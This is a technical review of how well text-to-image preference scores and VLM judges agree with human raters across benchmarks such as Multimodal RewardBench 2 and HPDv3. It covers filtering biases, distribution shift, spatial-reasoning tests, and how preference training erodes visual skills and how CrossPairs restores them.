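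A score that is often wrong about single pairs of images can still rank generators well, because errors tend to average out over many pairs. Suppose one generator is better than another, and its images get the higher score in 60% of comparisons. Over 100 independent comparisons, the better generator will win about 60 times, with a standard deviation of about five. The majority will be wrong or tied only if that count falls to 50 or below, which is two standard deviations under the average, so the majority is right about 97% of the time.

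The effect holds up with less favourable numbers, given enough prompts. If people prefer generator A's image for 65% of prompts, and the score matches their choice 65% of the time whichever image they prefer, the score favours A for

0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 54.5% of prompts.

With 100 prompts, the majority then favours A only about 79% of the time, but with the 12,000 prompts in Ma and colleagues' benchmark it is practically certain to favour A.

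If all the comparisons share a bias, adding prompts makes the wrong answer look more certain instead of averaging the bias out. Suppose people have no preference between A and B, but A's colours are more saturated and the score ranks the more saturated image higher 55% of the time. Over 100 prompts, A wins most of the comparisons in about 82% of trials, and over 12,000 it practically always does.

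A high rank correlation is also weak evidence that a score depends on the prompt. The aesthetic predictor, which does not use the prompt, ranks generators almost as well as ImageReward. This is possible because generators that make more attractive images are often better at following prompts too.

Two features of the benchmark probably make it easier for HPSv3 to achieve a high correlation. Seven of the 11 generators also supplied images for its training data, so it had already trained on human votes on their output. The generators also differ widely in quality, with average HPSv3 scores ranging from 10.55 for the best to −0.24 for Stable Diffusion v2.0, so a metric can get much of the order right by separating the weak generators from the strong ones. The top four score between 10.26 and 10.55, and someone choosing between current generators cares most about gaps of that size.

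Rankings can also depend on the prompts. ImageReward placed DALL-E 2 third on users' prompts, as people did, but first on captions of photographs.

### What same-source test data can show

Success on held-out pairs shows that a model has learned something that carries over to new prompts, but not how much of this is specific to the dataset. Ma and colleagues provide a rough measure, because they also trained HPSv3's network separately on each of three older datasets. The version trained on Pick-a-Pic scored 70.6% on Pick-a-Pic's test set, while the versions trained on HPDv2 and ImageRewardDB both scored 64.4%. Training on the matching dataset gave an advantage of three to five points on ImageRewardDB's test set and about two on HPDv2's.

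Most of what the network learned was therefore also useful on the other datasets. The remaining two to six points could come from rater bias, through the tastes of particular raters or the instructions they received, or from a sampling artefact, through the choice of generators and prompts. The accuracy figures cannot separate these causes.

A result from Yang and colleagues suggests that accuracy depends on which generators produced the test images. They left Stable Diffusion 3.5 unchanged and trained only the small scoring network on top of it. This version scored 78.0% on HPDv2 and 72.3% on HPDv3, which both pair images from different generators. It scored 57.5%, about the same as the aesthetic predictor, on ImageRewardDB, where every image comes from Stable Diffusion. As with that predictor, either generator recognition or larger differences in quality could explain the gap.

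The same issue affects the highest accuracy reported on HPDv3, 86.7% from *HPSv3++* (2026). This model has a component that estimates from the image how capable the generator is and uses that estimate to adjust the score. An earlier stage of the model, without this component, scored about 77.5%. The later stage also changed other parts of the training, so the component may not explain the whole gain.

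The HPSv3++ paper also introduces a test set whose images all come from one generator, Qwen-Image, so recognising the generator is no help. People judged faithfulness and aesthetic quality separately, and HPSv3++ agreed with them on 88.1% of the faithfulness pairs and 79.1% of the aesthetic pairs. However, the developers had removed every pair on which two automatic judges, one of them HPSv3, both disagreed with the human label, which cut the faithfulness pairs from 145,000 to 95,000.

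Some of the removed labels were surely mistakes, but others may have been correct judgements that both automatic judges missed. If the test pairs were filtered at the same rate, HPSv3++'s accuracy on the original faithfulness labels could be from 58% to 92%, depending on how many of the removed labels it would have matched.

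## Agreement on newer generators and unfamiliar prompts

Preference models are much less accurate on images and prompts that differ from those in their training data. HPSv2's accuracy is 18 percentage points lower on HPDv3, which includes images from newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev, Kolors and Stable Diffusion 3, than on its own test set. Image pairs that divided annotators are unlikely to explain the drop, because Ma and colleagues describe a high agreement threshold for HPDv3's labels.

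HPSv3 is more than 11 points ahead of both HPSv2 and PickScore on HPDv3, but its training pairs come largely from the same generators, prompt sources and annotators as the test pairs. Its network was only about one point ahead when trained on HPDv2 alone, so most of the lead comes from training on data similar to the test pairs. HPSv3 needs to be tested on data collected by a different group as much as the older models do.

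### Multimodal RewardBench 2

Hu and colleagues built such a test from 1,000 text-to-image pairs. The images come from eight generators released in 2024 and 2025: GPT-Image-1, Imagen 3, Imagen 4, Imagen 4 Ultra, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The prompts come from five existing benchmarks, two of which, WISE and R2I-Bench, test whether a generator can apply world knowledge and reasoning.

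Before collecting human judgements, Hu and colleagues removed the image pairs that were easy for VLMs. They had nine VLMs judge every pair twice, once with the images in each order, and removed a pair if at least 90% of the 18 verdicts (17 or more) agreed.

Three professional annotators then judged each remaining pair without knowing which generator made which image. They rated each image's faithfulness to the prompt and its overall quality, and gave reasons, before stating an overall preference. Hu and colleagues dropped pairs on which the annotators differed widely or had no clear preference, about half of the pairs across the benchmark's three generation tasks. Annotators agreed 95.3% of the time on the remaining text-to-image pairs. This figure is high partly because of the selection, and partly because the annotation company had people review disagreements and correct judgements where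 necessary.

*AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) later tested several of the same models on these pairs. The table gives both sets of results as percentages. Random guessing would score 50%, and with 1,000 pairs each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

| Scorer | Type | Hu and colleagues | Kao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Image–text similarity | 51.0 | 52.6 |
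| ImageReward | Preference model | 54.0 | 53.0 |
| HPSv2 | Preference model | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| PickScore | Preference model | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| UnifiedReward | Preference model (VLM) | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| HPSv3 | Preference model (VLM) | 60.2 | 59.4 |
| VQAScore | VLM, no preference training | 58.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Prompted VLM judge | 50.4 | – |
| GPT-4o | Prompted VLM judge | 60.3 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Prompted VLM judge | 64.1 | – |
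| GPT-5 | Prompted VLM judge | 70.5 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Prompted VLM judge | – | 70.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Prompted VLM judge | 74.4 | – |

The best preference model does as well as GPT-4o, a VLM from 2024, but scores 14 points below Gemini 3 Pro, which is from late 2025. ImageReward and HPSv2 are only a few points better than guessing.

These figures cannot be compared directly with those from older test sets, because the filter removed pairs that VLMs find easy. Suppose a preference model is right about 85% of the easy pairs and 60% of the others. If 40% of all pairs are easy, its accuracy is 70% before filtering and 60% afterwards. Comparisons within the benchmark are sounder, since every scorer was tested on the same pairs. The exceptions are comparisons involving the nine VLMs used for filtering, which include GPT-5, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each of the nine had matched the majority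 verdict at least once in two tries on every pair the filter removed. The filter therefore probably lowered their accuracy more than that of Gemini 3 Pro or Qwen3-VL-32B, which were not used for filtering.

Judges that are more accurate on this benchmark also pick better images, at least among prompted VLMs. Hu and colleagues generated eight images per prompt and had each of seven VLM judges pick one by a knockout tournament. The correlation between the judges' accuracy and the quality of the images they picked was above 0.8. When GPT-5 chose the images, FLUX's score on another benchmark, GenAI-Bench, rose from 73% to 79%.

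Asking a judge model several times and taking a majority vote helps little. Nine votes raised the accuracy of the GPT and Gemini models by about one point and did not improve Qwen3-VL's. Voting cancels errors that vary from one attempt to the next, so most of these judges' errors must be consistent.

### Distribution shift and different criteria

Hu and colleagues suggest that preference models do poorly here because several of them learned from older generators' images. The best support for this comes from comparing the same scorers on different test sets, as Kao and colleagues did:

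| Scorer | HPDv3 | Pick-a-Pic | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 74.0 | 67.3 | 59.4 |
| UnifiedReward | 65.8 | 68.8 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 62.6 | 63.8 | 64.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.6 | 70.3 | 70.8 |

If the newer benchmark were simply harder, every scorer would do worse on it. HPSv3 falls by almost 15 points between HPDv3 and the newer benchmark, but Gemini 3 Flash rises by five. On HPDv3, HPSv3 beats Gemini 3 Flash by eight points, and on the newer benchmark it trails by eleven. Much of what HPSv3 learned must therefore be specific to data like its own. (Its 67.3% on Pick-a-Pic is also closer to the 65.1% that Yang and colleagues measured than to the 72.8% in the original paper.)

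These datasets differ in their raters' instructions as well as in the age of their images. HPDv2's raters were told to put attractiveness first, while Hu and colleagues' annotators rated faithfulness before anything else. HPSv2 could therefore reproduce its own raters' judgements accurately and still disagree with Hu and colleagues' annotators. That disagreement would be rater bias, and training on newer images labelled under the old instructions would not remove it.

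The prompted VLMs had an advantage here because Hu and colleagues gave them instructions very close to the annotators' own guidelines, whereas a preference model's criteria are fixed by its training. A VLM also sees both images at once, while a preference model scores each image alone. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro therefore lead partly because they judge better and partly because they were given a better description of the task. To separate these causes, HPDv3's raters could judge the newer pairs under their original instructions. If HPSv3 agreed with those raters much more than with Hu and colleagues' annotators, different criteria would explain a large part of its drop.

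The prompts also matter. Kao and colleagues break the results down by prompt source:

| Prompt source | Pairs | PickScore | HPSv3 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalMuse | 390 | 57.2 | 54.0 | 69.8 |
| OneIG-Bench | 278 | 54.3 | 60.4 | 73.2 |
| R2I-Bench | 128 | 67.2 | 68.0 | 70.7 |
| RealUnify | 93 | 53.8 | 68.9 | 78.5 |
| WISE | 111 | 57.7 | 56.7 | 65.0 |

HPSv3 is barely better than guessing on EvalMuse's prompts but gets 68.0% on R2I-Bench's. The R2I-Bench figure has a standard error of about four points because there are so few pairs, but the 14-point difference is too large to plausibly be chance. The newness of the images cannot explain it, since all five sources draw on the same pool of generators. The difference is probably due to the kind of prompt, although the share of close pairs may also vary between sources.

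### How much preference training adds

Hu and colleagues conclude that training on human preferences substantially improves accuracy. They compare UnifiedReward, at 59.8%, with its base network, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 50.4% as a prompted judge. They also compare HPSv3 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although HPSv3's base may be the older Qwen2-VL.

The base network may have done badly because it was shown both images and had to name the better one. Each pair was shown in both orders, so a judge that always names the first image scores exactly 50%, however much it can tell about the images. VQAScore uses the same network, also without preference training, but computes a separate score for each image from the probabilities of the network's answers. It reaches 58.3%. Compared with VQAScore, preference training adds only 1.5 points for UnifiedReward and 1.9 for HPSv3, about one standard error.

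The evidence is better for the CLIP-based PickScore, which beats CLIPScore by 7.6 points in Hu and colleagues' results and by 4.8 in Kao and colleagues'. PickScore was trained on people's choices in 2023 between images from Stable Diffusion and related models, so some of what it learned carries over to the generators of 2025. HPSv2 beats CLIPScore by less, 3.7 and 2.0 points, and ImageReward by 3.0 and 0.4. Because ImageReward is built on BLIP, CLIPScore does not show how well its network would do without preference training.

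PickScore and HPSv2 started from the same version of CLIP, and PickScore did better despite having fewer training pairs. Pick-a-Pic's users judged images for prompts they had written, and they weren't told to put looks first. Their choices may therefore be closer to those of annotators who check whether an image matches its prompt, but the two datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Pairs from one generator

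About 57% of the pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2 compare two images from the same generator. These are harder for VLM judges than pairs from different generators:

| Judge | Same generator | Different generators |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.4 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5 | 66.8 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.1 | 71.0 |

When two images come from different generators, one may be better in several ways because generators often differ in overall ability, and a judge can choose correctly by noticing any one of them. In human comparisons across the benchmark, GPT-Image-1 won 60.4% of the time and FLUX only 36.8%. Two images from the same generator usually share a style and a level of polish, and the better one may differ only in a detail. In one pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash, human raters rejected the image that shows only five people because the prompt asks for a different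 number, so a judge has to count the people to get this pair right.

Recognising a generator's look is no help on same-generator pairs, which could account for much of HPSv3's low accuracy on the benchmark. If it merely guessed on the pairs from a single generator, an overall accuracy of 60.2% would imply about 74% on the rest:

0.57 × 50% + 0.43 × 74% ≈ 60%

That is close to its accuracy on HPDv3, where most pairs mix generators. The calculation shows only that such a split is possible, because Hu and colleagues report separate figures for VLM judges but not for preference models. HPSv3 probably does better than chance on some of these pairs, since its training data includes choices between four Midjourney images for the same prompt.

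Ranking generators means comparing images from different ones, but picking the best of 64 images, or training a generator to raise the score, means comparing images from a single generator. Accuracy on mixed pairs will overstate how well a scorer works for these last two uses.

### HPSv3++ and training on a newer generator

If old training data causes the loss of accuracy, training on newer images should restore it. HPSv3++ tried this with Qwen-Image, a generator absent from HPSv3's training data. It first measured how much HPSv3's scores varied among images made from the same prompt. The standard deviation was 3.53 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which HPSv3 had trained on, and 2.79 for Qwen-Image. The paper took the smaller spread as a sign that HPSv3 was less able to tell unfamiliar images apart.

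The smaller spread might also mean that Qwen-Image's pictures are more alike in quality, as expected from a more reliable generator. After training on Qwen-Image comparisons, however, the model's spread for Qwen-Image doubled to 5.63, while its spread for Stable Diffusion 1.5 hardly changed (3.65). So the Qwen-Image pictures did differ in ways that the original model gave little weight to. But a wider spread does not by itself mean a better ranking, because training on pairs pushes scores apart whether or not the resulting order holds for new images.

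The new dataset, HPDv3++, has six generated images for each of about 185,000 prompts, roughly 31% of which are in Chinese. Annotators picked the best and worst of the six for faithfulness to the prompt, then did the same for aesthetic quality. Faithfulness covered objects, counts, actions, positions and written text. Aesthetic quality included composition, lighting, anatomy and physical plausibility, and an image with a malformed body could not be picked as best, however attractive it was.

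### How HPSv3++ was trained

The developers first moved HPSv3 to a newer VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, and then trained it on the new comparisons in two stages. The risk in the first stage was that learning from Qwen-Image would erase what the model had learned from HPDv3. At each training step they therefore computed two directions in which to change the network's weights, one that reduces the loss on the new data and one that reduces it on the old. If the dot product of the two is positive, the new direction also helps on the old data, and they used it unchanged. Otherwise they removed the conflicting part:

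adjusted = new − (new · old / |old|²) × old

Suppose there are only two weights, the new direction is (3, −1), and the old one is (0, 1). Their dot product is −1, and the adjusted direction is (3, 0). The update changes the first weight as it would have under the new direction and leaves the second unchanged.

In the second stage, the developers froze most of the network and added the component that adjusts the score for the generator's estimated capability. The score also depends on a number representing how far the generator has progressed in reinforcement learning. They trained this version on the aesthetic comparisons and on unlabelled images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image. For the unlabelled images, the training rewarded a wider spread of scores among images for the same prompt. It also included a ranking loss on pairs of images from different generators.

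| Version | HPDv3 | HPDv3++ aesthetics | HPDv3++ faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HPSv3 | 76.9 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| HPSv3 moved to Qwen3-VL | 77.6 | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| After stage 1 | 76.5 | 74.7 | 79.8 |
| After stage 2 (HPSv3++) | 86.7 | 79.1 | 88.1 |

Stage 1 raised accuracy on the new faithfulness pairs by more than 12 points and lowered it on HPDv3 by only about one point. This is good evidence that training on suitable new data can recover much of the accuracy lost on a new generator. However, the training and test pairs come from the same generator and annotators, so this is still a same-source test.

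The ten-point gain on HPDv3 came entirely in stage 2, when the developers introduced the ranking loss on pairs from different generators. No person had labelled those pairs, so their order presumably follows the known strength of the generators. This training would teach a model to score stronger generators' images higher, which is often correct on HPDv3 because most of its pairs mix generators. Much of the gain may therefore come from recognising generators.

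The stage 2 gain on faithfulness needs another explanation, because those pairs all come from Qwen-Image. It is also odd that training with aesthetic labels improved faithfulness by eight points. The two sets of labels come from the same pool of prompts and images, so stage 2 may have used some images that also appear in the faithfulness test.

The gains are smaller on outside tests. HPSv3++ scores 76.3% on GenAI-Bench, 5.5 points above HPSv3. On MJ-Bench, it gains 0.8 points on matching the prompt and 1.1 on image quality. It does slightly worse than HPSv3's published results on the test sets of ImageRewardDB (66.0%) and Pick-a-Pic (70.5%). Although the annotators judged faithfulness and aesthetic quality separately, HPSv3++ returns a single score, so a user cannot tell which of the two raised it.

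### A filter that favours its own judges

The developers dropped the HPDv3++ labels that conflicted with the judgements of both Qwen3-VL-32B and the original HPSv3. This removes mistakes, but also any correct human labels that both models get wrong, which are the most useful examples for teaching a new model what the old ones missed.

The filter also inflates the judges' agreement with the human labels. Suppose two judges each match the human label on 60% of pairs and err independently. Both disagree with the label on 16% of pairs. Removing those pairs leaves 84 of every 100, and each judge matches the label on 60 of them, or 71%.

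The results in the table fit this pattern. The original HPSv3, which was used in the filtering, scores 74.5% and 73.3% on HPDv3++. The Qwen3-VL version of HPSv3, which was not used in the filtering, scores about six to seven points lower on the same pairs, although it does slightly better on HPDv3. The filter probably accounts for much of the gap on HPDv3++. The Qwen3-VL version is the fairer baseline for HPSv3++, because HPSv3++ was trained starting from it.

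### Judges with written criteria

Kao and colleagues took a different approach to unfamiliar images. Instead of training a network on many thousands of comparisons, they used 256 to work out a set of written rules for a VLM to apply. Gemini 3 Flash looked at each pair, explained why people might have preferred the chosen image, and turned the explanation into general rules. A VLM then estimated the probability that each image satisfied each rule. The final score is a weighted sum of these probabilities:

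score = weight 1 × P(rule 1 satisfied) + weight 2 × P(rule 2 satisfied) + …

Kao and colleagues found the weights by fitting a logistic regression to the human choices, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful rules to zero. They kept at most 20 rules with positive weights. Over ten rounds, they looked for pairs that the current rules ranked wrongly and had Gemini 3 Flash propose new rules to cover them.

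With Qwen3-VL-8B applying the rules, the method scored 62.5% on Multimodal RewardBench 2 when the 256 pairs came from HPDv3 and 62.4% when they came from Pick-a-Pic. HPSv3, trained on more than a million pairs, scored 59.4%. On HPDv3's own test set, HPSv3 did better, scoring 74.0% against 63.9% for the rules. A short list of rules cannot capture everything that predicts choices in HPDv3, but its accuracy is almost as high on new data. The three-point lead on the newer benchmark is modest given the number of pairs, and may be partly because Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model, wrote the rules.

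The rules helped most when a VLM had to score images one at a time. Without them, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 26.5% in this mode when Kao and colleagues counted ties as errors, and 58.0% with half a point for each tie. These figures imply that the model gave both images the same score in 63% of pairs and chose correctly in about 72% of the rest. The first figure is below chance because the model's scores were too coarse to separate most pairs, and the rules gave it a finer scale. The rules mattered less for stronger judges that compare two images directly. Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.8% without them and at best 71.4% with them.

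In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM to write new criteria for each prompt. Given a prompt and two images, the model lists what to check, weights each item, scores both images from 0 to 4 on every item, and picks the image with the higher weighted total. They trained it on 31,835 pairs for which Gemini 3.1 Pro had written example criteria and scores that agreed with the human choice. The larger version, with 9 billion parameters, scores 72.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, about 12 points more than HPSv3 and close to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

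This shows that a fairly small model trained on human choices can do well on recent generators. The test was partly familiar, though, because some of the training pairs come from EvalMuse-40K, and EvalMuse also supplied 39% of the benchmark's prompts. Kan and colleagues also collected new comparisons between images from ten generators, including recent ones like Seedream 5.0. The gain over HPSv3 therefore combines the effects of a newer base network, newer images, more familiar prompts and explicit criteria. On GenAI-Bench their model scores 74.1%, slightly less than the 76.3% reported for HPSv3++, so its advantage may not hold on every outside test.

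### Images from Southeast Asia

The lowest agreement comes from a test on images of Southeast Asian culture. In *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model*, Cahyawijaya, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that could select good training data for the region. They averaged each image's human ratings from SEA-VL, a Southeast Asian image dataset. They then drew 500 random pairs in which one image had a higher average rating, and counted how often each model also scored that image higher.

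| Model | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 38.4% |
| ImageReward | 39.4% |
| UnifiedReward | 44.2% |
| VisionReward | 46.6% |

With 500 pairs, the results for HPSv2 and ImageReward are too far below 50% to be chance. However, the design does not support the conclusion that these models give higher scores to the images that Southeast Asian raters like least. Cahyawijaya and colleagues do not say that the two images in a pair shared a prompt, and preference training does not put scores for different prompts on a common scale.

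Average scores can differ widely between image subjects. In Ma and colleagues' benchmark, images from the generator Kolors average 11.79 on HPSv3 for characters and 9.89 for natural scenery, a gap several times larger than the one between the best four generators. If raters tended to score pictures of local dishes higher than pictures of ceremonies, and a model tended to do the reverse, most pairs that mixed the two subjects would count as errors, even if the model ranked the pictures of each dish and each ceremony correctly.

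Ties may also have lowered some of the results, because a tie counted as a failure. This could have affected UnifiedReward if it often gives two images the same rating, but is unlikely to have affected HPSv2 and ImageReward, whose continuous scores rarely tie.

Cahyawijaya and colleagues wanted to select images using a fixed score threshold, so the poor agreement is a problem whatever its cause. A fixed threshold compares images across prompts, and if scores are consistently low for some subjects, it will remove good pictures of them. The researchers chose UnifiedReward, which was faster than VisionReward, and kept images it rated 3 or above. Whether preference models misjudge Southeast Asian images is a separate question. Answering it would require people from the region to judge pairs of images made from the same prompt.

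## Tests of whether the score reads the prompt

In an ordinary comparison, the image people choose is often both more attractive and more faithful to the prompt, so a preference model can predict their choice without using the prompt. Collecting more such pairs helps little, because generators that make better-looking images also tend to follow prompts more closely.

Su and colleagues therefore reversed the comparison by pairing each image with two prompts, a true description and a false one. The preference model passes if it scores the true description higher. The image's looks cannot decide the result because both scores are for the same image.

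### One picture, two prompts

For example, a photograph might show a stove with a frying pan on the left burner and a kettle on the right. The true prompt describes this arrangement, and the false prompt swaps the two objects. Both prompts contain the same words, so a model that only checks which objects are present cannot tell them apart.

The test applies the Bradley–Terry formula to prompts instead of images:

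P(true prompt wins) = sigmoid(score(image, true prompt) − score(image, false prompt))

The image-only part of the score cancels out of this gap. Suppose the photograph's image-only part is 1.00, and the prompt-dependent part is 0.31 for the true prompt and 0.34 for the false one. The scores are 1.31 and 1.34, so the gap is −0.03 and the model fails. If a more polished copy of the photograph had an image-only part of 2.00, its scores would be 2.31 and 2.34, but the gap would still be −0.03.

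If the false prompt asks for a toaster instead of a kettle and the prompt-dependent part of the score falls to −0.40, the gap is 0.71 and the model passes easily. A model can therefore detect a missing object without distinguishing left from right.

### Results by skill

To run the test at scale, Su and colleagues converted several existing vision benchmarks into pairs of prompts. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the true prompt got the higher score, where guessing would get 50%. The last column shows a general VLM without preference training, using its probability of answering "Yes" as the score.

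| Test | False prompt | CLIP | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | Same things, arranged differently | 55.4 | 56.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 | 66.9 | 83.4 |
| SugarCrepe, add | Extra object or attribute | 89.9 | 96.1 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 79.9 | 98.3 |
| SugarCrepe, replace | Wrong object or attribute | 85.4 | 88.4 | 80.6 | 81.9 | 78.2 | 95.4 |
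| SugarCrepe, swap | Attributes exchanged between objects | 71.9 | 83.9 | 64.9 | 67.0 | 72.1 | 95.7 |
| CVBench, relations | Wrong spatial relation | 53.5 | 51.8 | 51.7 | 48.9 | 79.1 | 89.2 |
| WhatsUp | Wrong position | 48.9 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 85.9 | 97.0 |
| CVBench, counts | Wrong number | 57.8 | 55.6 | 52.8 | 56.2 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
| CountBench | Wrong number, up to ten | 82.6 | 63.4 | 73.8 | 79.9 | 87.2 | 85.9 |

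The three models from 2023 respond to the prompt, usually giving a lower score when the prompt mentions something that isn't in the picture. But they perform close to chance on Winoground and on both tests of position, where the picture contains the right things in the wrong arrangement.

PickScore and HPSv2 probably inherited this weakness, since plain CLIP has it too. All three combine the prompt and the image only at the last step, which makes it hard to check which object has which property. ImageReward combines them earlier and does much better on swapped attributes, but no better on position. Preference training didn't help the CLIP-based models here. PickScore scores below CLIP on seven of the eight tests, and HPSv2 does on six.

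HPSv3 is far better than the older models at position, but worse than all of them at detecting extra or replaced objects. This weakness is surprising in the largest network of the group, and the test itself may be partly responsible.

### A complication in comparing prompts

Preference models learn only by comparing images that share a prompt, so training doesn't stop a model from giving generally higher scores to, say, longer prompts. The fixed-image test removes the effect of the image, but it does not remove any such effect of the prompt alone.

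This could explain HPSv3's odd result. A false prompt that adds an object is also longer than the true one. If HPSv3's scores tend to rise with the amount of detail in the prompt, it will fail some of these pairs even when the missing object lowers its score. Winoground is balanced because each caption is true of one image and false of the other, so a model that always gave the same caption the higher score would get exactly 50%. But if much of the score depends on the prompt alone, that would still hide a small, correct response to the image.

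A complementary test keeps the prompt fixed and compares images that look as alike as possible. In *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write prompts that place several objects in a scene, such as a stove with a frying pan and kettle, then change one to three of the spatial relations. The same generator produced an image from each version, and people checked that the first image matched the original prompt and the second did not. The preference model then scored both images under the original prompt.

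On 365 such pairs, ImageReward was right 47.9% of the time, PickScore 50.9% and HPSv2.1, a later release of HPSv2, 46.3%. With a standard error of about 2.6 points, all three results are consistent with guessing. A part of the score that depends only on the prompt cannot explain this, because both images in a pair have the same prompt. The older models therefore do have trouble with spatial relations. HPSv3 was right 65.2% of the time, well below the 95.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general VLM.

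A tester can cancel the image-only and prompt-only parts together by taking two images with a matching prompt for each, adding the scores of the two correct pairings, and subtracting those of the two wrong ones. A positive result means that the model responds correctly to the match between image and prompt. Winoground and Tang and colleagues' pairs both have the structure needed for this test. It would show whether the older models have a weak but correct signal under the noise, though a signal that weak would still be of little use to someone who takes the score as it stands.

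### Whether preference training erodes these skills

Su and colleagues conclude that preference training destroys much of a VLM's ability to check an image against a prompt. In their most striking comparison, HPSv3 scores 66.9% on Winoground, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they describe as the model HPSv3 was trained from, scores 83.4%. But Ma and colleagues name the older Qwen2-VL as HPSv3's base.

If Ma and colleagues are right, the comparison is between HPSv3 and a newer network than its base, Qwen2-VL-7B. The newer network may have been better at these tasks from the start, which could explain part of the 16.5-point gap. Running Qwen2-VL-7B through the same tests would show how large that part is. Without that figure, the results show that HPSv3 does worse than a good VLM of the same size, but not how much preference training reduced its performance.

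The size of the gap also depends on how the tester questions the VLM. In the test with 365 pairs, Tang and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B both images and asked it to choose, averaging over both orders. It scored 60.2%, five points below HPSv3. The same network did no better than guessing when Hu and colleagues used it this way. The result counts against treating the VLM as simply the better judge, though it doesn't refute the erosion claim.

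Su and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment. They measured the skills of a smaller VLM, Qwen3-2B, then trained it on ImageRewardDB's human choices for three passes through the data. They adjusted only the last nine layers of its language model and a new output layer that produces the score. The last column of the table shows a version trained on extra data called CrossPairs, which the next part describes.

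| Test | Before training | After human choices only | With CrossPairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices (ImageRewardDB) | 55.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| Winoground | 75.9 | 66.8 | 71.6 |
| SugarCrepe, add | 98.2 | 93.7 | 97.5 |
| SugarCrepe, replace | 94.2 | 88.1 | 92.8 |
| SugarCrepe, swap | 93.4 | 84.4 | 91.9 |
| CVBench, relations | 87.3 | 78.9 | 74.5 |
| WhatsUp | 91.2 | 73.2 | 92.2 |
| CVBench, counts | 60.4 | 59.0 | 71.7 |
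| CountBench | 82.8 | 82.9 | 90.2 |
| Average of the eight vision tests | 85.4 | 78.4 | 85.3 |

Training on human choices raised agreement with people by 11 points and lowered the average on the vision tests by seven points. Scores on position fell most, while scores on counting hardly changed. The same thing happened with another VLM, SmolVLM2-2.2B, whose average fell from 76.1% to 69.4%. The base network is known in both cases, so the claim that this training erodes visual ability holds for these two networks, whatever HPSv3 was built on.

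### Remedies that failed

Su and colleagues tried several standard ways to stop a network from losing old skills while it learns a new one. They trained fewer layers, or used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. These changes preserved slightly more visual skill, though none came close to the original network's level, and they reduced agreement with people. The losses of visual skill were larger early in training than late, so overfitting to the human choices is not the main cause.

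They also merged the trained network with the original by averaging their weights:

merged weights = (1 − λ) × original + λ × trained

With λ between 0 and 1, the merged networks' scores on the vision tests fell below a straight line between the two original networks' scores, and they were especially poor when λ was small.

That result suggests a different explanation, that the merged network may have kept the information about the picture but its output layer did not turn it into a higher or lower score. A merged network with a small λ is almost identical to the original, so it should keep most of the original's visual ability. Its output layer, however, came from the trained version and was trained on that version's signals. The large early losses are also consistent with this explanation, because the output layer started from random values.

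Su and colleagues tried another remedy that didn't add a new output layer. They kept the VLM's probability of answering "Yes" as the score and trained that probability to match human choices. Visual skill stayed near its original level at first and declined only mildly, but agreement with people ended about two points lower than with the new output layer. The old answer format may protect the network's skills, or it may keep scores for different prompts on a common scale, which improves results on the fixed-image test. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

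A score that doesn't reflect what the network can detect is as unhelpful to a user as a score from a network that can't detect it. The difference matters to a developer because retraining an output layer is much easier than restoring lost knowledge.

### CrossPairs

The remedy that worked was to train on fixed-image pairs as well as human choices. Su and colleagues call these CrossPairs. Each has one image, a true prompt and a false prompt, and the loss is the usual one:

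loss = −log sigmoid(score(image, true prompt) − score(image, false prompt))

A network that ignores the prompt can still do well on an ordinary pair. If its scores for the two images differ by 2 in the right direction, the loss is only 0.13. On a CrossPair, its two scores are identical, so the loss is 0.69 however attractive the image is. The network can reduce that loss only by responding to the prompt.

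Su and colleagues made the pairs from existing image collections, without asking anyone for new judgements:

| Source | Pairs | How they made the false prompt |
|---|---|---|
| TallyQA (photographs) | 10,318 | Changed a count by one |
| SpatialSense (photographs) | 9,712 | Reversed a spatial relation |
| CLEVR (computer-drawn shapes) | 8,750 | Swapped attributes between objects |
| VSR (photographs) | 6,664 | Reversed a spatial relation |
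| ColorSwap (AI-generated images) | 2,000 | Swapped colours between objects |

These 37,444 pairs made up just under a quarter of the training data, and ImageRewardDB supplied the rest. As the table of Qwen3-2B's results shows, the average on the vision tests returned almost to its original level, and agreement with people stayed at 66.3%. The network regained about half of what it had lost on Winoground and became better at counting than before, but its score on the relations part of CVBench fell a further four points.

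CrossPairs also allow a shortcut, because a network can sometimes identify the false prompt from the words alone. For example, a lamp is more often above a table than under one. This shortcut is more likely to work when the false prompt is made by a rule that reverses a relation or changes a count. ColorSwap avoids the problem because each of its prompts is true of one image. Among the tests, Winoground avoids it for the same reason, so the half-recovery on Winoground is a more cautious estimate of the gain than the average.

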